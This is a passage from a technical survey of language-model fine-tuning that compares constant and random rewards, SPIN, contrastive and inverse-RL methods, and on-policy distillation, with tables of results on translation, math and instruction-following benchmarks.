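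Each single update still changes the model. In the example, four updates in five make the correction slightly less likely, and the fifth makes it more likely by a larger amount. If a model samples only a few times from each prefix, it will usually get only the small updates, which favor what it already tends to do. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) simulated this in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* by applying one REINFORCE step, with a constant reward of 1, to each of 10,000 next-token distributions from a translation model. The step was far more likely to raise the total probability of the ten most likely tokens than to lower it. Average entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, fell from 2.9 to 2.85.

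This concentration of probability on outputs that were already likely is called distribution sharpening. It can improve results without adding knowledge. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one raises the right answer to 0.73. But if the right answer has probability 0.3 and two wrong answers have 0.5 and 0.2, the same operation lowers the right answer to 0.24. Sharpening also makes improbable prefixes rarer, so it may reduce the harm from exposure bias, but it doesn't teach a model how to continue from a bad prefix. Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect and needs no training.

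### Constant rewards in translation

Choshen and colleagues then used REINFORCE to train a German–English translation model on sentences from its existing training data. Its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with a reward based on BLEU, and to 30.72 with a constant reward of 1. They concluded that sharpening, which they call the peakiness effect, may account for part of the gains that others had credited to the reward.

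Another of their results supports the same conclusion. Subtracting a constant from all rewards, so that they average zero, leaves the expected gradient unchanged and usually makes training less noisy. A model that was learning from differences in BLEU should have learned at least as well after this change, but their model stopped learning.

They also doubted that REINFORCE could do much more than sharpen a translation model. In simulations where the reward favored one correct token, that token became the most likely within 100,000 steps only if it started as the second most likely. When the real model's first choice was wrong, the correct token ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

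Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the comparison with two starting models. One had already been trained on the talk subtitles used for all the reinforcement learning, and the other had been trained on a different collection. They also tested self-training, in which the model learns from its own translations as if they were references. The table gives BLEU scores with a beam of five.

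| Training | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Self-training | not reported | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| SFT on the references | not reported | 29.38 |

On unfamiliar text, constant rewards made the translations worse at the usual learning rate, so the unchanged score in the table is presumably the starting model's. At a tenth of that learning rate, constant rewards raised the score by 0.09 points on average and self-training raised it by 0.1. Rewards based on BLEU raised it by up to 4.5 points with policy gradients and 6.7 with minimum risk training. In this setting, training on the model's own outputs for new source sentences helped very little without a signal about quality.

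Sharpening doesn't explain these gains. Training with a constant reward raised the probability of the most likely token more than any other method did, but produced the smallest improvement. There is some evidence that sharpening helps when a real reward is present. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 during training gave a more peaked model than sampling at 1, and a higher BLEU score (23.8 against 22.6). But the lower temperature also changed which translations received rewards.

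The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Choshen and colleagues trained on familiar text, where even a real reward gained only 0.4 points, which a small side effect could match. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found small gains on familiar text, but their constant reward raised the probability of the most likely token there by only about 1%, compared with 25% for the BLEU reward, so it barely tested whether sharpening helps. Choshen and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.005, compared with 0.0001 for Kiegeland and Kreutzer's usual runs. The software and schedules differ, but larger steps would make the noise in individual updates matter more. Choshen and colleagues also ended training when BLEU on a development set stopped improving, so human references still influenced how far the constant-reward model drifted.

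Sharpening could plausibly raise BLEU by a few tenths of a point for a model that is already good at its task. The larger gains on unfamiliar text required a reward that varied with quality. Neither study measured hallucinations under a constant reward, so it is unclear whether the reduction Wang and Sennrich found came from the prefixes or the metric.

### Random rewards in mathematical reasoning

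Developers often train models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with a random one. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Shao and colleagues also report gains of 15 points or more from rewarding incorrect answers.

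They used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples a group of responses to each problem and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The number $A_i$, called the advantage, replaces the reward in the policy gradient. A constant reward would make every numerator zero, so GRPO would learn nothing. With random rewards, some responses in a group get a positive advantage and others a negative one, but a response's expected advantage is zero whatever it contains. By the argument above, the expected gradient should still be zero.

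Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits large updates. GRPO reuses a batch of samples for several updates. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ likelier than it was when sampled, the algorithm stops raising its probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that started at 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. A token that started at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never affects its increase. This asymmetry may reinforce behaviors that are already common in the model's responses. One such behavior is reasoning in computer code without running it, which grew from 65% to over 90% of Qwen's responses and seems to suit these problems. Models without a useful behavior to amplify, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing.

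Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this account. They derived a bound on the bias that clipping introduces and concluded that the bias is too weak to act as a learning signal. They agree that clipping lowers entropy, but found that lower entropy alone did not improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards for Llama and QwQ models. They argue that random rewards do less harm to a strong model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes instead that lower entropy consistently drives the improvement across model families.

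Some of Qwen's gain may also come from test problems that were in its training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites an experiment in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains, and on a 2025 contest most of the benefit from random rewards disappeared.

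Changing the prompt alone can make a similar difference. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the accuracies in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized scores and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least outperform the same model before training with a better prompt. If the reported starting score is too low, training can appear to improve reasoning when it only makes the model answer in a more suitable format.

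Contamination can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model saved at different stages of its training. At the end of the main pretraining stage, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 percentage points and random rewards by 4.3. Shortly after training on more task-focused text began, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points, though most of that gain came from four of eight runs. Across twelve copies from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three copies. Given this much variation within one model, it is not surprising that teams using different models have disagreed.

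Mao and colleagues also proved that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Any gains must come from what the model has already learned, from the prompts, or from the way the algorithm turns noise into updates. The prompts clearly mattered. When the researchers replaced each problem with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, though picking that run required the correct answers. When they removed the instruction as well, no run exceeded 23% at any point.

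In one experiment, they tested whether a model needs to train on its own responses. They collected responses from two copies of the model, one from just before the change in training data and one from just after. They trained each copy on each set of responses, with identical random rewards. The table shows the average gain in percentage points over 16 runs.

| Source of the responses | Earlier copy learns | Later copy learns |
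|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later copy | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The earlier copy gained less from training on its own responses than from training on the later copy's. If the main benefit had come from practice on its own prefixes, its own responses should have helped it more. The runs varied too widely for the exact averages to be reliable, and the responses stayed fixed while the models changed. Still, the results suggest that the state of the model being trained and the quality of the responses matter more than whether that model wrote them.

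Random-reward experiments show that reinforcement learning can make an existing skill easier to use without new judgments and without teaching recovery from errors. The grid of prefixes and preferences leaves out this source of improvement. This effect could account for some of the gain from online preference fine-tuning, especially on tasks where the SFT model has a skill it seldom uses. Researchers could estimate its size by training a copy of the same SFT model with the same algorithm and random rewards, then subtracting that copy's gain from the gain with preferences. None of the experiments above did this with human preferences. Sharpening may also help more on mathematics problems with one correct answer than on open-ended requests.

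### Imitating samples from earlier checkpoints

Other methods don't use a reward. In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) run SFT once, saving ten checkpoints, and sample a response to every training prompt from each checkpoint. They then train a fresh copy of the starting model on these samples with the ordinary SFT loss, using the original demonstration instead a quarter of the time.

Averaged over the six tasks the models were trained for, the new method beat ordinary SFT by only 1.3 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.6 for one with 3 billion and 0.2 for one with 8 billion. It preserved other abilities much better than SFT did. On ARC-Challenge, a science test not used in training, SFT cut the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 84.1 to 53.2, while the new method left it at 83.1.

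Khan and colleagues found that models forget more the further training moves them from their starting distribution. A model's own outputs are close to what it would write anyway, so training on them requires smaller changes and causes less forgetting. This benefit is unrelated to recovering from bad prefixes, but in an evaluation with varied prompts, it could look like a benefit of correcting exposure bias.

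The samples also carry information from the demonstrations, because the saved versions had trained on those demonstrations. A stronger model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote the demonstrations, and Khan and colleagues filtered them for correctness. In a simpler baseline from the same study, training the smallest model on outputs from its own starting version raised its MATH score from 48.1 to 57.1, compared with 62.4 for SFT. This gain is more puzzling, because training on unfiltered samples from the model's full distribution should leave the model roughly unchanged. The gain could come from sampling at a low temperature, which would sharpen the distribution, or from keeping only correct answers, which would add a judgment.

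### Contrasting demonstrations with the model's samples

Demonstrations can also supply a comparison without further human work, if training assumes that a demonstration is better than whatever the model wrote. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) does this in rounds. Let $\pi_k$ be the model at the start of a round, $y$ a demonstration, and $y'$ a response to the same prompt sampled from $\pi_k$. SPIN computes the margin

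$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_k(y'\mid x)}$$

and minimizes $-\log\sigma(m)$. This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the preferred response. The next round uses new samples from the updated model.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), which introduced SPIN, reports significant improvements on a range of benchmarks, with better results than models trained on additional human data or AI feedback. It also proves that training converges only when the model's distribution matches that of the demonstrations. SFT has the same target, so with unlimited data and a model that could represent the demonstrator exactly, both methods would learn the same distribution.

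Swamy and colleagues proved a closer connection. Replace $-\log\sigma(m)$ with $-m$, set $\beta$ to 1, and draw the samples from the current model. The gradient of the loss is then

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the SFT gradient. The second is a policy gradient with a constant reward, so it is zero in expectation. This linear form of SPIN therefore makes the same updates as SFT in expectation, and the sampling adds only noise. The proof needs no assumption about what the model can represent, so it also applies to small or misspecified models.

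SPIN itself uses the logistic loss, but each round still starts in the same direction as SFT. Every margin is zero at that point, as at the start of DPO, so every pair gets a weight of one half. The samples' contribution to the gradient again averages to zero, which leaves the SFT gradient times $\beta/2$. Any advantage over SFT has to develop later in the round.

SPIN's results could come to differ from SFT's in several ways. A pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05 by the time its margin reaches 3, so SPIN concentrates on demonstrations that it has not yet separated from the model's samples. SFT does not reduce the weight of demonstrations in this way and may overfit. The samples also go out of date as the model changes. Lowering the probability of text from $\pi_k$ then pushes the model further in the direction it has already moved, which may act partly like a higher learning rate. Sampling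 at a low temperature or from only the most likely tokens also keeps the samples' gradient from averaging to zero, because the samples no longer follow the model's own probabilities. Finally, optimizers that rescale or clip gradients can produce different results even when the average gradients are equal. A fair comparison would therefore tune the learning rate and length of SFT as carefully as SPIN's.

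These departures could produce real gains, but none shows the model an example of recovering from an error. SPIN can lower the probability of a wrong sum and of the text that followed it, so it is better suited to teaching a model to avoid errors than to recover from them.

*Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Feng, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) used a related loss that compares each demonstration with several negatives, or worse responses, at once. Feng and colleagues trained OpenLlama-3B on about 7,500 human-written instructions and responses. GPT-3.5 judged the model's responses to 1,000 new instructions against the human ones. In the table, "altered demonstrations" are a mixture of responses to other prompts, demonstrations cut short, and demonstrations with 15% of their tokens replaced by the model. The models in the first three rows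 were trained for 200 steps and the others for 1,000.

| Training | Win rate against human responses |
|---|---|
| SFT | 50.5% |
| Negatives written by the model | 56.0% |
| The same, ranked by similarity to the demonstration | 64.3% |
| SFT, longer training | 52.2% |
| Altered demonstrations as negatives | 57.6% |
| The same, ranked by similarity to the demonstration | 60.8% |

The best method beat SFT by 13.8 points, but only 5.5 came from contrasting the demonstrations with the model's own responses. The other 8.3 came from the ranking, an automatic judgment of quality. Without ranking, using altered demonstrations as negatives gained 5.4 points over its own SFT baseline, about as much as using complete responses from the model. So the contrast seems to help whether or not the negatives are text the model would write.

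Gains were smaller for the older GPT2-XL, where the best method led SFT by 3.5 points. With 1,000 judgments per model, chance could produce a difference of that size. Feng and colleagues also tried a form of scheduled sampling, which won 27.0% of comparisons for OpenLlama-3B and 8.6% for GPT2-XL, far below SFT. Putting the model's own tokens in the prefix greatly worsened the results when the target didn't fit them.

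### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning can say something about prefixes that no demonstration contains. In its basic form, it alternates between two steps that pursue opposite goals:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{r}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

One step searches a limited class of rewards for one that scores demonstrations higher than the model's samples. The other uses reinforcement learning to train the model to score well on that reward. Because the reward differs between responses, the policy gradient can be nonzero.

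What the model learns about recovering from its mistakes depends on how the learned reward generalizes. Suppose the demonstrations are bills with correct totals, while the model's totals are often wrong. If the reward favors correct totals, it would give a high score to a bill in which the model made a mistake and corrected it, even if no demonstration contained a correction. But if the human writers also use shorter sentences, the reward might favor those instead, which would separate the demonstrations from the model's outputs equally well and teach the model nothing about arithmetic.

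Swamy and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one by Sun and van der Schaar and one by Wulfmeier and colleagues, in which inverse reinforcement learning outperformed ordinary SFT. By Ran Wei's argument, this advantage would come from correcting exposure bias, since both methods use the same demonstrations and no one has added preferences. Swamy and colleagues propose instead that a rule for recognizing good responses can be easier to learn than a rule for writing them. A gain over SFT fits both explanations, so it doesn't by itself show that training on the model's own prefixes was responsible.

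## On-policy distillation: a teacher corrects the student's own outputs

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses, and a stronger teacher model's probabilities show, token by token, where the teacher would have written something else. The student therefore gets a target after every prefix it reaches, whereas a reward inferred from demonstrations gives one score to a whole response. This is on-policy imitation, the least familiar cell of the grid, with a model in the role of DAgger's expert. Nobody has to compare or grade responses, so it comes closest to testing what correcting exposure bias can achieve without new preferences.

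### How the training works

The student first needs enough SFT to write responses that the teacher can usefully judge. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The student samples a response $y$ to a prompt $x$.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes the probability it would have given each token after the same prefix. It writes nothing itself, so this takes a single pass.
3. Each token gets a score, $A_t = \log\frac{q(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}$, where $s_t$ is the prefix, $q$ the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student.
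4. An update makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable.

Suppose the student writes on a bill that 17 times 6 is 112. If it gave "112" a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.002, the score is $\ln(0.002/0.4) = -5.3$, which strongly discourages the mistake. If the student then starts a correction, to which it gave a probability of 0.02 and the teacher gives 0.2, the score is $+2.3$. The method can therefore teach the student both to avoid mistakes and to recover from them, as long as the teacher favors a correction and the student sometimes tries one.

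Averaged over the tokens the student might choose, the score is the negative of a KL divergence. KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. With $v$ running over the possible next tokens,

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,q)=\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{q(v)}.$$

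Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices, so it is large when the student neglects something the teacher likes. Reverse KL averages over the student's choices, so it is large when the student writes something the teacher finds improbable. The steps above reduce reverse KL, whereas SFT on the teacher's responses reduces forward KL. In this invented example, the student is too limited to match the teacher exactly:

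| | Good token | Other good token | Bad token | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | | |
| Broad student | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Forward KL favors the broad student, which picks the bad token 30% of the time, while reverse KL favors the narrow one, which gives one of the good tokens almost no probability. Switching from forward to reverse KL can therefore improve a student's output even if the prefixes stay the same.

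The penalty in the usual preference fine-tuning objective is also a reverse KL, measured from the SFT model. Replacing the SFT model with the teacher and dropping the reward gives on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) implemented this with a one-line change to existing reinforcement learning code.

Most implementations simplify the objective. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive the gradient of reverse KL over whole responses, in which each token's update depends on the log ratios of the entire response. In the four steps above, each token's update depends only on its own log ratio. A token that leads to later mistakes is therefore penalized if the teacher assigns it a low probability, but not for the mistakes that follow. Thinking Machines Lab tried including the log ratios of later tokens and saw no improvement.

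### Varying the prefixes and the divergence separately

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, tested the source of the training responses and the choice of divergence separately. At each training step, their method uses the student's own responses with probability $\lambda$ and responses from a fixed dataset otherwise. In both cases the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, and the divergence can be forward KL, reverse KL or a blend. With the divergence held fixed, moving $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 changes only where the prefixes come from.

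The experiments are now dated. The students were T5 models with 77 to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. All of them had already been through SFT on the task.

Students of every size summarized news articles better when all or half of their training text was student-written than when all of it was fixed. When the models always picked their most probable token, the choice of divergence made little difference, so the gain there came with the switch to student-written prefixes. With random sampling, divergences closer to reverse KL did better. The smallest student also did better with on-policy training on 5% of the articles, without any human summaries, than with ordinary distillation on the full dataset.

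Translation and grade-school arithmetic gave the same ordering, and training only on student-written text usually worked best. Averaged over student sizes, the gain from on-policy training was 2.1 times the gain from the usual distillation methods on summarization, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic. Training on fixed text therefore produced about half the gain of on-policy training.

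Some of that doubling may come from more varied training text. The arithmetic dataset had about 5,300 worked solutions, and training ran for 40,000 steps of 32 responses each. A student trained on fixed text would have seen each solution about 240 times, while the on-policy student trained on newly written solutions throughout. This objection applies less to the summarization runs, which would have repeated each article only about six times.

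The instruction-following results are harder to attribute to correcting exposure bias. Agarwal and colleagues trained a student on a large collection of instructions and tested it on two sets of tasks it had not trained on. On-policy training with reverse KL raised accuracy by 2 percentage points on one and 1 on the other, and reverse KL did much better than forward KL. But the student had to answer directly, without written reasoning. Most of these answers are very short, so errors in the student's own earlier text had little chance to affect what it wrote next.

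### From 55% to 74% on a mathematics contest

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, shows larger gains. The Qwen team trained its smaller models first on responses from larger ones (off-policy distillation) and then on the small models' own responses, with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B as teacher. For comparison, it also followed the off-policy stage with reinforcement learning instead.

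| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation added 19.4 points with a tenth of the compute used for reinforcement learning. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teachers, which had already been through reinforcement learning themselves and score 81.4% and 85.7% on the same contest. The comparison also doesn't include a model that continued off-policy distillation, so we can't tell how many of the 19.4 points would have come from training on more teacher-written text.

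Thinking Machines Lab tried to fill that gap. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on responses to 400,000 prompts, which gave 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then reached 70% in about 150 steps. Only two of the four figures in its comparison come from its own training runs:

| Training | AIME 2024 | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 400,000 prompts | 60% | measured |
| SFT on 2 million prompts | about 70% | extrapolated from the trend |
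| Reinforcement learning | 68% | taken from the Qwen team |
| SFT on 400,000 prompts, then on-policy distillation | 70% | measured |

The headline saving, 9 to 30 times less computation than SFT, depends on the extrapolated row. The trend implies that multiplying the data by five adds ten points. The 150 steps used about 77,000 prompts with four samples each, or about 308,000 responses. If SFT had continued on another 308,000 teacher responses, the same trend would add about 3.5 points, and the remaining 6.5 would come from the change of method.

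The teacher also changed, from QwQ-32B, which wrote the SFT responses, to Qwen3-8B for on-policy distillation. Qwen3-8B worked slightly better as a teacher than the Qwen3-32B used in the cost estimate. Off-policy distillation can also score above 70%, since DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen3-8B scores 86%.

### Denser feedback and what the teacher already knows

On-policy distillation is fast partly because the teacher scores every token, while reinforcement learning gives one reward per response. Thinking Machines Lab trained a base model with reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Both models learned from their own outputs, so correcting exposure bias can't explain the difference. The copy received denser feedback, and its teacher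 had already found a good strategy through reinforcement learning.

Thinking Machines Lab reports a 50- to 100-fold saving in computation. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) notes that the lab doesn't give separate GPU hours or running times for the two methods.

A teacher can also bring in human preferences. One stage of the Qwen3 teachers' training used a reward model built from human preference data. That probably matters little for contest mathematics, but it could matter a great deal for the helpfulness or style of a chat response. In one case the transfer is exact. Suppose the student is an SFT model and the teacher is the ideal preference-tuned version of it. By the formula behind DPO, the token scores of a response then add up, at the start of training, to

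$$\sum_t A_t = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x).$$

The teacher's signal is the reward minus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Such an experiment belongs with online preference training on the grid, even though it collects no new judgments. The older experiments are cleaner in this respect than the newer ones because their T5 teachers had only supervised training.

### A student damaged by compression

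A better-matched test comes from work on quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compressed small models to fewer than three bits per weight and used the uncompressed originals as teachers. A student taught by its own original is recovering lost ability rather than learning something new. The 0.6-billion-parameter students had a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher instead, because their own originals were too weak.

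Three Qwen3 models, each compressed to two sizes and then distilled on fixed text, kept 86% of their original performance on short questions but only 27% on MATH-500, where a solution takes about 410 tokens. One compressed student ended 70% of its MATH-500 solutions in a repeating loop, compared with 12% for the original model.

Chen and colleagues then gave the students either more distillation on fixed text or on-policy distillation, with the same prompts, number of steps and learning rates. Averaged over two models at two levels of compression, the scores were:

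| Test | Before | More fixed text | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 31.7 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| MATH-500 | 10.4 | 15.7 | 27.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | 29.8 | 31.9 | 41.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.5 | 31.0 | 43.8 |

On-policy training did better in all 16 comparisons. Tripling the fixed-text mathematics training still left it 9 to 18 points behind on-policy training on GSM8K. In the student that had looped on 70% of its solutions, on-policy training cut looping to 17%. This is about what one would expect if the student's own prefixes had been causing the failures.

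The two groups of students differed in more than their prefixes, though. The fixed-text students were trained with forward KL, while the on-policy students were trained with reverse KL and also rewarded for correct answers and working programs. Chen and colleagues show that the distillation term made up almost all of the loss, but that doesn't show how much the reward contributed. Rewards measured against a group average cancel out across the group, so the reward term can stay near zero while having a large effect on the model.

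On-policy training also improved results on the short questions, which the researchers scored without having the model generate anything. For the most heavily damaged 4-billion-parameter student, the average score rose from 42.6 to 52.8. Exposure bias can't affect scores measured this way, so some of the repair was a general improvement rather than a correction of exposure bias.

Very few SFT models are as damaged as these students, which were quantized to below three bits per weight. Imitation theory predicts that on-policy training helps most when a student can't represent its teacher, and these students are an extreme example. The experiment is strong evidence that a model's own prefixes can matter a great deal, but we can't infer much from its 10-point margins about an undamaged chat model.

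### Whether the student learns to repair late errors

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter student that trained on only the first 30% of each of its responses did about as well as one that trained on every token, while one that trained on only the last 30% barely learned anything. If on-policy distillation worked mainly by teaching the student to recover from its errors, we would expect the opposite. Errors accumulate over a response, so the later parts should be the most instructive.

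The teacher's own limits may explain this. When the researchers had the teacher finish responses that the student had begun, its accuracy dropped quickly toward the student's as the student's part got longer. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, measured a similar decline. After 1,000 tokens of the student's reasoning, the teacher was 37 percentage points more likely than the student to reach the right answer, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points more likely. They used only responses longer than 16,000 tokens, which probably include many where the student had gone too far wrong to recover, so the decline may be gentler in ordinary responses.

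In terms of the imitation bounds, recoverability was poor late in these responses, so practice there helps little. It can even do harm, because the teacher's probabilities become less reliable on text unlike its own. Li and colleagues got their best results with responses capped at 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. At 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, training became unstable, and in the longest runs the instability began at the end of the responses and spread toward the beginning.

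A teacher can also fail to penalize an error that follows from earlier ones. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The teacher penalizes the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the preceding text. The student learns to avoid starting that line of reasoning, but not how to recover once it has started.

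These findings suggest that much of the gain comes from avoiding early mistakes. This can still count as correcting exposure bias, because even the first 30% of a long response consists almost entirely of the student's own text. But better early choices would also help a student that had no trouble continuing its own prefixes. To separate the two explanations, researchers would also have to train on the opening tokens of teacher-written responses and compare the results.

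There is some evidence on the other side. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, estimated how likely a student was to reach the right answer after each possible next token. They used these estimates to work out which change to the student would help most, and compared its direction with that of the change the teacher's signal would make. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student on reading comprehension, the average score was 0.058 on responses with wrong final answers and 0.001 on those with right ones. The teacher's guidance was therefore more useful on failed responses, though even there most of it was unrelated to success. Failed responses also include the tokens before the first mistake, so the result could come from the teacher helping the student avoid mistakes, recover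 from them, or both.

The same analysis shows an obstacle to learning recovery. With reverse KL, the push toward a token is proportional to the probability the student already gives it. A student that almost never writes "that should be 102" will be slow to start, even if the teacher gives those words a high probability.

Reasoning models often reconsider, with words such as "wait" or "hmm", and here the teacher's signal makes a visible difference. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own responses with three kinds of teacher and tested it on three math contests.

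| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before distillation | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B as teacher | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B as teacher, shown the solution | 35.0% |
| The student itself as teacher, shown the solution | 30.8% |

An ordinary teacher supported the student's use of words that signaled reconsideration. A teacher that had seen the solution penalized those words because it didn't need to reconsider. Models trained by such teachers checked their work and backtracked less. All three students trained on their own prefixes, but only one improved. Training on these prefixes gave the students a chance to learn to recover from mistakes, but whether they gained or lost that ability depended on the teacher.

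Li and colleagues found the same dependence on the teacher in two experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. When the teacher was a version of this model improved by reinforcement learning, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. The student did not improve when the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, even though that model scored slightly higher than the improved version. In the second experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model taught the improved version, which lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. If practice on its own prefixes were the main benefit, a stronger teacher should not have made the student worse. Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher must have capabilities beyond what the student has already seen in training, and must reason in a compatible way.

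### Less forgetting

Khan and colleagues used saved checkpoints to show that models forget less when they train on text close to their own. Thinking Machines Lab found that on-policy distillation can also restore what SFT has already made a model forget. The lab taught Qwen3-8B the company's internal documents and tested the model on those documents and on IF-eval, which measures how well a model follows explicit instructions.

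| Model | Questions on documents | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| SFT on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| SFT on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The teacher in the last row was the original Qwen3-8B, and the prompts were unrelated to the documents. On-policy distillation restored most of the lost instruction-following, and the model kept its new knowledge.

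SFT can cause forgetting even when the model trains on its own text. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-32B on responses sampled from the same model. This should change nothing on average, but IF-eval scores fell at every practical learning rate. The suggested reason is that each batch differs by chance from the model's true distribution, so each update shifts the model slightly. The stored responses then no longer match what the model would write, and the differences build up. On-policy distillation instead draws new samples from the current student and keeps the teacher fixed, so training can pull the student back toward the teacher.

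Forgetting and exposure bias both make an SFT model write worse responses, so comparing win rates would not distinguish them. To separate the two, one could replace the model's own prefix with a correct one, since a forgotten skill would still be missing.

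## The same preference labels with fixed and freshly sampled responses

Offline preference fine-tuning adds preference information to SFT without sampling new responses during training. Its gain over SFT is a first estimate of how much preference information helps by itself. Comparing offline and online training from the same labels then shows how much fresh responses add.

### What offline training gains over SFT

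The gain from training on fixed responses varies a great deal between models. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) applied DPO to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had only had SFT. The response pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by many different models, and a reward model chose the better response in each pair. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the length-corrected win rate rose from 8.5% to 14.2%. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) also used UltraFeedback, with a different judge. The win rate of Zephyr-7B rose from 8.1% to 20.8%, while that of the smaller Phi-2 rose only from 5.8% to 6.0%.

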